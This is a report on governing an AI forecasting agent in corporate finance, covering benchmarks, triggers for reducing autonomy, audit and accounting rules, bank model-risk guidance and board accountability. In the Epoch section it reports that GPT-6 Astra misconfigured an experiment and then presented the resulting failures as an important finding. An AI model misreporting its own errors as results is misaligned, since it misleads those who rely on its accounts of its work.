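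Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has reached parity. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, even when the news does not justify it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, and it describes its own comparisons in client work as a small sample. The paper also cites Metaculus professionals winning "by a large margin", a finding that the 2026 results have superseded. Its point about prices still matters for a finance department, because an agent forecasting the pump maker's third-quarter orders has no market price to rely on.

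Models do less well on tests of office work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the previous round, found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then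 presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A forecasting agent could similarly mistake a broken data feed for a fall in demand.

Epoch's tasks resemble the agent's commentary and scenario work more than its calculations. The agent can be expected to make the same kinds of error, but Epoch's percentage scores can't be applied to it directly. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models are also improving quickly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

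The benchmark closest to corporate finance comes from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which had 11 language models run a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The lender starts with $15 million in cash, and the run ends if cash falls below zero. Each month the model can close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. It gets an accurate picture of the company's finances only by closing the books, and any money it raises takes one to six months to arrive.

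Only 16% of the runs lasted all 132 months. GPT-5.4 studied the company at the start, then did nothing in 99% of months until the money ran out. The largest Qwen model ran forecasts repeatedly but almost never closed the books, so it kept building on an optimistic plan it had not checked against the accounts. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened. A three-year trial would have ended just before that, while most of the companies that later failed were still solvent.

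Two finance professionals also ran the lender, and both kept it solvent throughout. Their average final score was $152 million, against $79 million for the best model. But the comparison may be unfair. The two professionals have the same years of experience as the two experts who checked the simulator. If they are the same people, they already knew how it worked.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain. A small Qwen model survived 80% of its runs and the largest one 20%, which Han and colleagues present as evidence that size does not predict success. But each model had only five runs, so the difference is four survivals against one. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

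Han and colleagues masked dates and company names to stop the models from using remembered events such as the pandemic. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that such masking often fails, but most runs ended in insolvency, so remembered events can't have helped much. The simulated lender has private accounts, delayed results and decisions that limit later ones, so it resembles the pump maker more closely than any forecasting contest does. However, the models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones might do far better. A real finance chief also has more than three options and can phone the bank. The pump maker can still borrow one of the benchmark's tests for its own trial and check whether the agent keeps consulting up-to-date accounts after a year of routine months.

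### When to lower autonomy

If the pump maker grants the 2% permission, it should decide at the same time what conditions will end it. Although raising autonomy calls for evidence and a decision, lowering it should happen automatically, because otherwise the agent will keep running until the company holds a meeting.

| Trigger | How the company notices | What changes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, a gradual loss of accuracy | Error above 3% in two periods in a row, or above 6% in one | A person approves every forecast |
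| Model update | The vendor's notice, or a new version number in the log | The new version runs in shadow beside the old one |
| New data source | A request to connect it, or a change in the format of an existing source | A person approves every forecast that uses it |
| Acquisition | The company signs the deal | The agent only drafts forecasts for the acquired business |

Requiring misses in two consecutive periods, as COSO's forecasting example does, prevents many false alarms. Suppose a sound agent misses the tolerance by chance in one month out of ten. Lowering its autonomy after a single miss would penalize it at least once in 72% of years, compared with about 10% if two misses in a row were required.

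The disadvantage of the two-period rule is that it acts slowly. An agent that starts missing the tolerance in half of all months will run for six months on average before it misses twice in a row. The pump maker therefore adds the second limit, under which one very large error is enough to remove the agent's permission. Its third-quarter forecast was 6.2% too high. Under the two-period rule alone, the agent would have kept its permission until the fourth-quarter results arrived in January, but under the second limit it would have lost it in October.

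Someone then has to find the cause, because COSO's two remedies, retraining the model and going back to an earlier version, solve different problems. An earlier version helps if an update caused the errors. Retraining helps if customers now behave differently and the company has enough new data to retrain it. Neither would have helped with the distributor's order, a single event that the model lacked the information to identify. Retraining on that quarter could cause the model to forecast an early order every April.

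A model update needs its own trigger because it can change the agent's behavior overnight. In one of COSO's case examples, a legal team used AI to find clauses in contracts. A vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse, a quarterly check caught the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. A team can restore an old version only if the vendor keeps it available, so the pump maker's contract should require this and advance notice of updates.

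In another COSO example, a supply-chain team checks a vendor's updated model by comparing its demand forecasts with recent results. If the new model is a language model, its training data may include some of the public news from those months, so the old and new versions should also run side by side on live data. COSO describes this kind of comparison for an expense-monitoring model, where the control owner and the reviewers sign off before the new version goes live.

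Updates also weaken the evidence the company has already collected. If the vendor changes the model every three months, each version produces at most three monthly forecasts. Three forecasts without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%. Results from earlier versions still provide some evidence, especially about the company's data and procedures, but the approver shouldn't combine them as if they came from one agent.

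A new data source can cause errors even when the model stays the same. COSO's contract tool was accurate on clean documents and much worse on scanned faxes. In another example, a freight carrier changed its data format, and fuel surcharges disappeared from a company's cost reports. The company then added a nightly check that compares the fields it expects with those it receives. The pump maker could use the same check on its order data, since missing orders would otherwise look like falling demand.

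After an acquisition, the agent's record covers only the original business, and the acquired one may have different seasonal patterns, customers and accounting categories. The pump maker can let the agent keep its permission for the original business if the two forecasts remain separate. The agent should start with shadow running for the acquired business, and it should not publish a combined total until it has passed for both.

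Lowering autonomy also requires people who can take over. According to the register, a planner will update the forecast by hand if the agent fails, which is realistic only if a planner has done it recently. The pump maker could have someone prepare one forecast a quarter without the agent. That would preserve the skill and give the company a fresh comparison for calculating the agent's forecast value added.

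## What financial reporting and supervisory rules require

The pump maker can decide how rough a forecast may be when it uses it only to schedule shifts and order steel. Once the same forecast supports a figure in the company's published accounts, accounting rules govern the assumptions, and an outside auditor tests how the company arrived at them.

### When a forecast enters the accounts

Accounts mostly record what has happened, but some of their figures depend on what will happen next. *AS 2501*, the US standard for auditing such figures, calls them accounting estimates and notes that they generally involve subjective assumptions. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. Three common judgements depend on the company's own forecasts.

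| Judgement | What the company has to decide | Forecast it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment | Whether a factory or other asset will bring in enough cash to justify its value in the accounts | Cash flows over the asset's remaining life |
| Deferred tax asset | Whether it will earn enough taxable profit to use past losses and other deductions | Taxable profit, often for several years |
| Going concern | Whether there is substantial doubt that it can pay its debts as they fall due | Cash for the year after it issues the accounts, under US rules |

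Each judgement has a threshold, so a small change in the forecast can make a large difference to the accounts. For example, a US company has to reduce a deferred tax asset if there is a more than 50% chance that it will never use part of the asset.

Suppose the pump maker has a plant recorded in its accounts at $50 million, with eight years of use left. The plant loses a large customer, so the company must test it for impairment at the end of December. In the same month, a distributor orders early to beat a January price rise, and the agent again misclassifies the order as growth.

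Under US rules, the first step compares the $50 million with the total cash the plant is expected to generate, without discounting later years. A correct forecast is $6.1 million a year, or $48.8 million in total, so the plant fails the test. The agent's mistake adds $300,000 a year, because the plant makes only one of the pumps in the early order. That raises the total to $51.2 million, so the plant passes.

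A plant that fails the impairment test has to be written down to its fair value. If fair value is close to the plant's expected cash flow of $6.1 million a year discounted at 9%, it is about $34 million, and the company should report a loss of about $16 million. Because of a 5% forecast error, the company reports none of that loss.

How a company corrects a wrong forecast depends on why it was wrong. If circumstances changed after the company made the estimate, it adjusts the figure from then on. If it overlooked or misused facts that existed when it prepared the accounts, the result is an error under US rules, and if the error is material, the company has to correct accounts it has already published. The company had the salesperson's email about the price rise in December, even though the agent could not read it, so the missing loss would probably count as an error.

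IAS 36, the international accounting standard on impairment, requires companies to base their cash flow projections on the most recent budgets or forecasts that management has approved. A forecast that an agent published under a standing rule might not count as approved by management. Management also has to examine why past projections differed from actual cash flows, which is hard if the agent has overwritten the earlier projections.

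The US rules on going concern have a similar condition. A plan to fix a cash shortage generally counts in the assessment only if someone with the right authority has approved it before the financial statements are issued. If an agent shows that using up surplus steel would save $4 million, the company can't count that saving until a person with that authority approves the plan.

A forecast can also affect the accounts without appearing in them, because many controllers look for bookkeeping mistakes by comparing actual results with the forecast. If a clerk enters a $2 million sale twice and the agent refreshes its forecast from the same ledger, both figures rise and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. The controller should therefore compare results with the locked copy of an earlier forecast.

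### What US law requires of managers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes senior managers personally responsible for published accounts. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify the company's annual and interim reports. They confirm that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that they are responsible for the company's controls. Under Section 906, an officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't comply faces up to 10 years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to 20.

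Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that give reasonable assurance that published accounts are reliable. Management must assess every year whether those procedures work, and the auditors of larger listed companies must give their own opinion on this.

A company can still use an agent under these duties, and the chief financial officer doesn't have to redo its calculations. But the officer who signs cannot delegate the certification to the agent or its vendor. Two named people would have certified accounts that omitted the $16 million loss.

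An older law affects what the agent may do as well as what it calculates. Since 1977, US-listed companies have had to keep controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A signature on one purchase order is a specific authorisation, while a policy such as the pump maker's $6,000 limit on budget moves can be a general one.

It is less clear that anyone authorised the steel the company bought after the April forecast, because the ordering rule dates from when the chief financial officer still accepted each forecast. Courts have not settled whether a general authorisation remains valid when an agent replaces the person whose judgement it relied on. Until they do, the head of purchasing should reapprove the rule whenever the company changes how it produces forecasts.

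### Testing the controller's review

In January the pump maker's controller receives the agent's cash-flow forecast for the plant, reads it and approves it. PCAOB's *AS 2201* sets out how auditors examine internal control, including a review like this one. They first consider whether the review's design would catch a material mistake if someone with the right authority and competence carried it out as described. They then test whether the controller carried it out that way. The controller's account is not enough evidence by itself, so auditors also inspect documents, watch the review or repeat it.

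The approval log doesn't help much either. In a 2013 alert, the PCAOB's staff warned auditors that a sign-off alone provides little or no evidence that a review works. Auditors need to know what the controller compared the forecast with, how large a difference would have prompted a question, and what the controller did about any differences.

This review fails because it can miss a difference large enough to change the test result. The agent's forecast passes the test by $1.2 million over eight years, or $150,000 a year, so the review has to detect an error of about 2%. If the controller questions only changes of 5% or more, the extra $300,000 a year goes unchecked. The same 5% rule would be fine for a plant whose forecast cash exceeded its value by $20 million. The controller should therefore calculate the margin before deciding how closely to review the forecast.

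Auditors also check that the information behind a review is complete and accurate. The early order would pass this check because the distributor did place it. The reviewer's competence is a harder test to pass, since a controller may know the impairment rules thoroughly but not know how distributors behave before a price rise. The pump maker could fix this by having the sales director confirm the growth assumption in writing.

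If the review is too weak, the company has a control deficiency even if the forecast turns out to be right. It is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that the company would fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. Management then can't conclude that its internal control is effective, and has to disclose the weakness. The pump maker could therefore have to disclose a material weakness in a year when its agent made no mistakes.

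Auditors examine the estimate itself under AS 2501. They can test the company's process, develop their own expectation, or review events after the date of the estimate. For the plant, the last approach takes the least work because the audit finishes in late February, and by then the distributor has ordered nothing for weeks.

An auditor testing the process could also find the mistake by comparing the forecast with the company's other assumptions. For example, a board presentation that shows flat sales would contradict an impairment test that assumes growth. But if one agent supplied both documents, they would agree, and their agreement would be little evidence that the forecast is sound.

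PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* on estimates lists impairments as an example and notes that subjective assumptions make estimates susceptible to management bias. An agent has no bonus that depends on avoiding a write-down, which is an argument for using an agent. But it can still reproduce the bias of whoever chose its settings or supplied its sales figures. PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a staff paper rather than a rule, warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. If the controller has already anchored on the agent's figure and the auditor starts from the controller's figure, the auditor's signature does not add an independent opinion.

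### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Auditing standards set out what auditors must test, but not how a company should control an AI system. COSO tried to fill that gap with its February 2026 guidance, whose advice on settings and model updates the pump maker follows. The guidance is not binding, but it has some indirect weight. US securities rules require management to assess internal control against a recognised framework, and most companies use the one COSO published in 2013. The new guidance covers how to apply that framework to generative AI, so an auditor may well use it as a reference.

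It starts from the premise that generative AI can be confidently wrong, so controls should treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation". Human checking should be proportionate to the risk. Where the impact is significant, COSO suggests separating AI assistance from the authoritative decision. At the pump maker, the agent could prepare the plant's cash flows, but the accounting system would take the figure from a memo the controller had written and signed.

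COSO also wants companies to ask whether generative AI is the right tool, since simpler software can be more reliable. An impairment test for one plant, for example, might need only a dozen assumptions and a spreadsheet. An agent could still help find evidence against those assumptions.

For forecasts that matter, the guidance recommends:

- a qualified reviewer for every material output, with formal thresholds for who signs off
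- citations, so that the reviewer can trace each claim to its source
- a record of contrary information when reviewers disagree
- tests on past data and comparison with a rival model
- regular comparison of forecasts with actual results, with an investigation of any large difference.

The record of contrary information would probably have helped the pump maker most, because the plant manager or a salesperson could have recorded the price rise there. Citations would have helped less, because the agent could have cited the distributor's order correctly and still misinterpreted it.

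In one of COSO's examples, a finance team used generative AI to model cash flow. One scenario took a customer's payment terms from an old contract, which distorted the projection of available cash. The team now makes every model take payment terms from a current, checked set of contracts. Such mistakes can be large enough to affect a going-concern judgement. If a customer that buys $2 million of pumps a month now pays after 90 days instead of 30, the old terms overstate the pump maker's cash by $4 million, which is as much as it needed to stay within the terms of its loan.

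COSO describes its examples as illustrative and gives no data on how many errors these controls prevent. Other work supports some of the advice, such as the research on supply-chain planners, which favours comparing adjustments with results. The full set of advice is reasonable, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### When a company relies on AI

How much evidence the pump maker needs depends on whether it relies on the agent. Under COSO's working definition, management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works.

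In the example, AI matches journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's books, to their supporting documents. Management relies on the AI if it approves the entries using only the AI's output, but not if the AI suggests matches and the person responsible redoes the matching, for all the entries or a sample, and documents the result.

If a company relies on AI as a control over financial reporting, the AI has to meet the same standard of evidence as any other such control. The company documents the prompt, settings and model version, explains how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keeps enough evidence to show that the control worked. If the company doesn't rely on the AI in this way, it may need less evidence.

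The definition is lenient about sampling. If the controller rechecks 50 of 5,000 entries, the other 4,950 still depend on the AI being right.

Forecasts are also harder to recheck than journal entries. A controller can check an entry against its invoice, but a forecast of the plant's 2031 cash flows has no actual figures to be checked against yet. A controller who approves the forecast after reading it and the agent's commentary is relying on the agent, while one who builds a separate estimate from the plant's order book and phones the sales team is not, even if the two estimates match. A controller who asks a second agent to check the first is relying on the second agent instead.

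The definition leaves open an intermediate case, in which the controller accepts the agent's data and arithmetic but tests the growth rate independently. A cautious company would treat this as relying on the agent for the data and keep the evidence.

For an impairment test, avoiding reliance is probably the better choice. The test happens once or twice a year and can determine whether the company records a $16 million loss, so a few days of an accountant's time costs little by comparison. Reliance makes more sense for thousands of small journal entries, where redoing the work would cancel the savings and the company can collect enough cases to measure the error rate.

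### Model risk rules for US banks

Bank supervisors' rules on models don't apply to the pump maker, but they are still useful to look at because banks have had formal guidance on forecasting models for longer than most companies. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their main document, SR 11-7 from 2011, with SR 26-2. The new document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates.

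A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that forecasts deposits with a regression has guidance on how to validate it. But if an agent runs the regression, raises the result by 3% because of something it read, and writes the explanation, the guidance doesn't cover the agent, even though its adjustment is the step that most needs a check. Under the footnote, the bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

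Even the parts that apply are not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, but they may act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

Two of its ideas would suit a forecasting agent anyway. "Effective challenge" means critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed. Many reviews of an agent's output would lack that standing, because an analyst who spots a problem may be unable to stop the forecast. The guidance also advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. At the pump maker, the early order caused errors in purchasing, staffing and credit because all three used the same forecast.

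The agencies promised, when they issued the guidance, to ask the industry about the part they had left out. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by late November 2026, so its questions are unknown.

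The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that regulators were discussing AI with banks but were not yet being prescriptive. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary, the OCC expected that banks might extend agentic AI to "material financial decisions" and warned that methods for validating it were still evolving.

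### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners that does cover agents. Following an executive order, it calls AI "Super Intelligence", but the term includes everything US law already defined as artificial intelligence. It tells examiners to consider the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it, rather than how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The pump maker's cash program and forecasting agent differ in the same way.

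Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework also separates two kinds of oversight. A human in the loop approves each output in advance, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. By that definition, a manager who receives a weekly report of completed payments is not on the loop, because the report arrives too late for the manager to stop them.

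According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Yet a bank that knows what its examiner may ask about will probably prepare answers. Morrison Foerster makes a milder version of this point, that the framework shows what examiners may consider.

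Other US authorities are moving in the same direction or want to go further. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September, before the OCC's framework appeared, state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

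### Singapore, the UK and the EU

Outside the US, the main documents differ in whom they cover and in how much force they have.

| Document | Who it covers | Force | Does it reach a forecasting agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's proposed guidelines on AI risk management (November 2025) | Financial institutions in Singapore | Supervisory guidelines, not law | Yes, the proposal includes AI agents |
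| IMDA's framework for agentic AI (2026) | Any organisation | Voluntary | Yes |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles (in effect since May 2024) | Banks with permission to calculate their capital using their own models | Supervisory expectations | Probably, if the agent's output meets the definition of a model |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies that provide or use AI in the EU | Law, with fines | Yes, but ordinary forecasting is not on the list of high-risk uses |

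The proposal from Singapore's central bank covers AI agents, unlike the US agencies' April guidance. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. A forecasting agent might rate low on complexity but high on reliance if purchasing and treasury act on everything it publishes. SAFR, the separate proposal for agents, would not add any duties. IMDA's voluntary framework is the only Singapore document written for companies like the pump maker.

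The UK principles predate most corporate agents, but they define a model more broadly than the American guidance does. Their definition covers qualitative outputs as well as numbers, so it could include an agent's written assessment of demand. The five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. A bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The principles are stricter than SR 26-2 because they do not exclude generative AI and supervisors expect banks to follow them.

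Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards of listed companies outside banking should declare in the annual report whether their material controls were effective, or explain why they have not made that declaration. This applies to financial years that began in January 2026 or later. A control over an agent's forecasts could be material if the company relies on those forecasts to prepare its accounts or manage its cash.

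The EU AI Act lists particular uses of AI as high-risk, and two of them are financial. One is assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for detecting fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Revenue forecasts, budgets and cash planning are not on the list.

A planning agent could still fall under the Act's list if it took on extra work. The pump maker's agent affects its distributor's credit limit, but the credit rule does not apply because the distributor is a company. The rule probably would apply if the pump maker also sold on credit to individual customers and used the agent to judge whether they could pay. The Act also lists several employment uses, which would include evaluating individual workers to decide whose contracts to end, but not forecasting that the factory needs 15 temporary workers.

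Under the original timetable, the duties for these listed uses were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A company with a listed use therefore needs to check the amended text, but the date doesn't matter for ordinary forecasting.

### Who answers for public guidance

Under the pump maker's register, the agent may not release guidance, but the figures executives announce may come from the agent's forecast. Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company can generally defeat an investor lawsuit over a forecast if it identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, investors must still prove that the officer who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

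This protection does not cover financial statements prepared under US accounting rules. If the pump maker used the same mistaken growth rate in its guidance and its impairment test, the 1995 law could protect the guidance but not the impairment test.

In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. The court compared someone who only prepares the words to a speechwriter. On that reasoning, the company and the officers who approve guidance are responsible for it, no matter how much of it an agent wrote.

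A smaller Canadian case supports the same conclusion. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind other courts and did not involve investors, but a company that blames its forecasting agent should expect a similar response.

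The law is much less settled on how using an agent affects what a company is treated as knowing. Suppose the agent's records include a scenario in which a distributor is buying early and next quarter's revenue falls to $194 million. The chief financial officer never opens it and tells investors to expect $206 million. The officer did not actually know about the scenario, but the company's own system had produced it. US courts already disagree about when the knowledge of employees other than the speaker counts as the company's, and they have not settled how to treat information that only an agent had processed.

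A second open question concerns statements of belief. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the company reached it. Courts have treated some accounting estimates, including goodwill, as opinions. If the pump maker writes that "management believes" the plant will recover its cost, investors might reasonably assume that a manager examined the question. A court would have to decide whether the statement is misleading if the manager only clicked "approve." The investors' case against Zillow may offer some help, because it concerns what managers told the market about a pricing model while they were allegedly adding to its prices.

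Guidance can also leak by accident. In another COSO example, an assistant that drafted a company's shareholder letters included unpublished internal forecasts. The team then blocked unpublished figures unless investor relations had checked them. Under Regulation FD, a US-listed company that gives material information to selected investors must also make it public. An agent with access to forecasts therefore shouldn't be able to send messages outside the company, even if it isn't allowed to change any data.

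### When directors rely on an agent's forecast

Directors can't check every figure they receive, and company law doesn't require them to. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely on outside experts, if the company selected the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence.

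An agent does not fit easily into any of these categories. It isn't an officer or employee, and the law's wording on experts refers to a "person". Its forecast might count as a company record, but it is safer for the chief financial officer to review the forecast and present it as their own, which makes it an officer's report.

Directors can rely on an officer's forecast only if the officer understands it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the law protected "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that the presentation did not qualify, partly because the chief executive had not properly informed himself about the deal. A finance chief who presents an agent's forecast but cannot explain why it shows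 revenue growing by 3% would be in a similar position.

Directors face less financial risk than the case suggests, because Delaware changed its law soon afterwards. Companies can now protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

Australian law has been stricter about published accounts. In the Centro case of 2011, directors had approved accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management had prepared the accounts and an outside auditor had checked them, but the court held that because the directors knew about the debt, they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error. The same reasoning could apply to a director who knew about a January price rise and approved an agent's forecast that ignored it.

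## How finance, risk, internal audit and the board share the approval

The law holds officers and directors responsible for the forecasts they rely on, but each company chooses who may give an agent more autonomy. At the pump maker, several people could claim the right to decide. The head of FP&A knows the agent best, and the treasurer has to use its cash forecasts. The risk manager looks for what could go wrong, and the internal auditors will later check whether the arrangement works. If all four sign, there may be no one who actually made the decision.

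### The three lines

Many companies divide this kind of work according to the Three Lines Model, the Institute of Internal Auditors' update of the older "Three Lines of Defense" (IIA, 2020). People in the first line run an activity and manage its risks. People in the second line monitor those risks, offer expertise and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports to the board. The board decides how much risk the company may take and delegates the running of the company to management.

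Finance proposes using a forecasting agent, runs it and owns the risk. The risk department, or a model validation team in a bank, challenges the proposal. Internal audit gives assurance, which is an independent opinion on whether the controls work.

The IIA counts support functions as first line, though it notes that some people disagree. Its view fits here because finance operates the agent. Finance staff may still think of themselves as the second line, since they check other departments' figures. Finance keeps responsibility for the risk after the risk department reviews the proposal, so it can't defend a bad forecast by pointing to the review.

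Under the model, all the roles operate at the same time despite their numbering, so a form need not pass from finance to risk to audit. The model also doesn't make the risk department fully independent, because risk managers are part of management whatever their reporting line, and a chief executive can often overrule them. Internal auditors answer to the board, which hires and fires their head, so the board can expect the most objective view from them.

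### Should internal audit sign?

One way to apply the model is to have finance, risk and internal audit all sign before an agent gains autonomy. If each would miss 40% of badly designed permissions, and their misses were unrelated, only about 6% would get past all three. But at the pump maker they would all read the same file, which finance prepared. If the file leaves out a system that uses the forecast, all three could easily miss the omission, and the third signature would add very little.

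A bigger problem arises a year later if the head of internal audit signed the approval and an auditor finds that its conditions were too weak, because the auditor then has to criticise the boss's decision. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) call the tendency to overlook faults in one's own work self-review bias. Under the Standards, internal auditors "must refrain from assessing specific activities for which they were previously responsible". The Standards presume that auditors can't objectively judge an activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months.

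The Three Lines Model also tells auditors not to make management's decisions, including decisions about risk. Giving an agent permission to publish is such a decision. If the head of internal audit signed every approval, he or she would have a continuing role outside auditing, and the board would need someone else to examine the company's agents, such as an outside firm that reports directly to the board.

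The best argument for involving auditors anyway is that an audit after launch comes too late to prevent a bad design. An auditor who had asked in March which systems used the pump maker's forecast could have prevented $2.4 million of orders that an autumn audit could only have explained. Protiviti's *From assurance to intelligence* (2026) recommends that internal audit provide information about risk "at or before the moment decisions are made". Tapestry Networks' *The evolving role of internal audit* (2026), which reports on late-2025 meetings of audit committee chairs and internal audit executives, includes similar views. Sergio Rodriguez, head of internal audit and compliance at the distributor Watsco, said auditors should join projects early because the business doesn't notice every risk immediately.

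Internal audit can still advise early without signing the approval. The Standards let an audit department audit something it has advised on if its head confirms that the advice does not compromise objectivity and assigns staff accordingly. The pump maker has four internal auditors, so one can comment on the design and another can test it later.

Urvashi Royjain, deputy head of internal audit at East West Bank, told the Tapestry Networks meetings that her team sets aside about 10% of its budget for advice. When new projects roll out, she said, "we don't audit them after—we advise as we go". Taken literally, that would leave the board without an independent test of those projects. A company that works this way should hire someone else to test them.

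Auditors can keep their names off the approval and still lack independence. One possible problem the Standards describe is a head of internal audit who reports to the chief financial officer and audits treasury, which also reports to the chief financial officer. The pump maker's treasury depends on the agent's cash forecast, so the company's head of internal audit should report to the board's audit committee, and to the chief executive on administrative matters. The Standards also warn against judging auditors by the savings or job cuts they bring about in the department they examine. An auditor judged that way would have a reason to be lenient about an agent that saves staff time.

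### Advice, veto and approval

The pump maker can use the views of all these people if it states in advance what effect each view has.

- **Advice** goes to the decision-maker, who must reply in writing but may disagree. Internal audit and the IT security team give advice.
- **A veto** stops the request until the requester meets a condition or someone more senior overrules the objection. The risk manager has a veto.
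- **Approval** commits the company and accepts the risk that remains. One person gives it, in this case the chief financial officer.

Advice can be mistaken for approval. If an auditor's memo ends with "internal audit has no objection", readers will treat it as approval. The memo should list risks and unanswered questions without concluding whether to go ahead.

A risk manager with a veto may be blamed if the agent fails but gets no credit for the time it saves, so the safest choice is to object to everything. To discourage this, the pump maker requires the risk manager to state what evidence or condition would lift each veto. The chief financial officer can appeal a veto to the chief executive, which keeps the risk manager from running the finance department. The audit committee hears about every veto that the chief executive overrules.

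### Who answers when a forecast fails?

In a paper with EY, FP&A Trends Group uses the term "Accountable Architect" for the person who sets an agent's limits and answers for its results. The Architect needs to understand the company's strategy and what drives its performance, which technical training alone won't teach. For each agent, the company records the Architect's name, the agent's limits, the situations that need human judgement and the rules for passing exceptions to a person. At the pump maker, the head of FP&A is the Architect and proposes the limits, and the finance systems manager enters them.

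Nick Arzenton argues in the same paper that the business must own the forecast. He says of finance, "we enable the business, but we do not own it", and gives it the narrower job of explaining how the agent produced the forecast and making the process transparent.

Suppose the pump maker's forecast shows $9 million in cash at the end of March, but the company has $5 million, which is below the $6 million minimum required by one of its loans. If the Architect is responsible, the investigation starts with whether the head of FP&A should have let the agent publish within those limits, and probably ends with tighter limits or better data. If the business owns the forecast, the investigation starts with the treasurer and the sales director, and with who knew that a large customer would pay late. It probably ends with a change in how sales staff report such news.

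The better starting point depends on what went wrong.

| Cause of the shortfall | Who could have prevented it | What the company should change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took payment terms from an expired contract | Head of FP&A, who chose its data sources | The list of approved sources |
| An account manager knew the customer would pay late but told nobody in finance | Sales director | How sales staff report late payments |
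| The treasurer doubted the forecast but let it stand | Treasurer | When the treasurer must withdraw a forecast |
| The risk manager warned about late payments, and the company went ahead without a safeguard | Chief financial officer, who accepted the risk | The conditions of the approval |

If only the Architect were responsible, the head of FP&A would have to answer for a phone call that someone in sales never made. The sales staff would also have less reason to make the call next time, because finance would answer for the forecast. Arzenton's view avoids this, but it is hard to apply once an agent publishes by itself, because the treasurer would be responsible for a forecast they had no chance to change before everyone else saw it. The company therefore has to let the treasurer correct or withdraw a published forecast.

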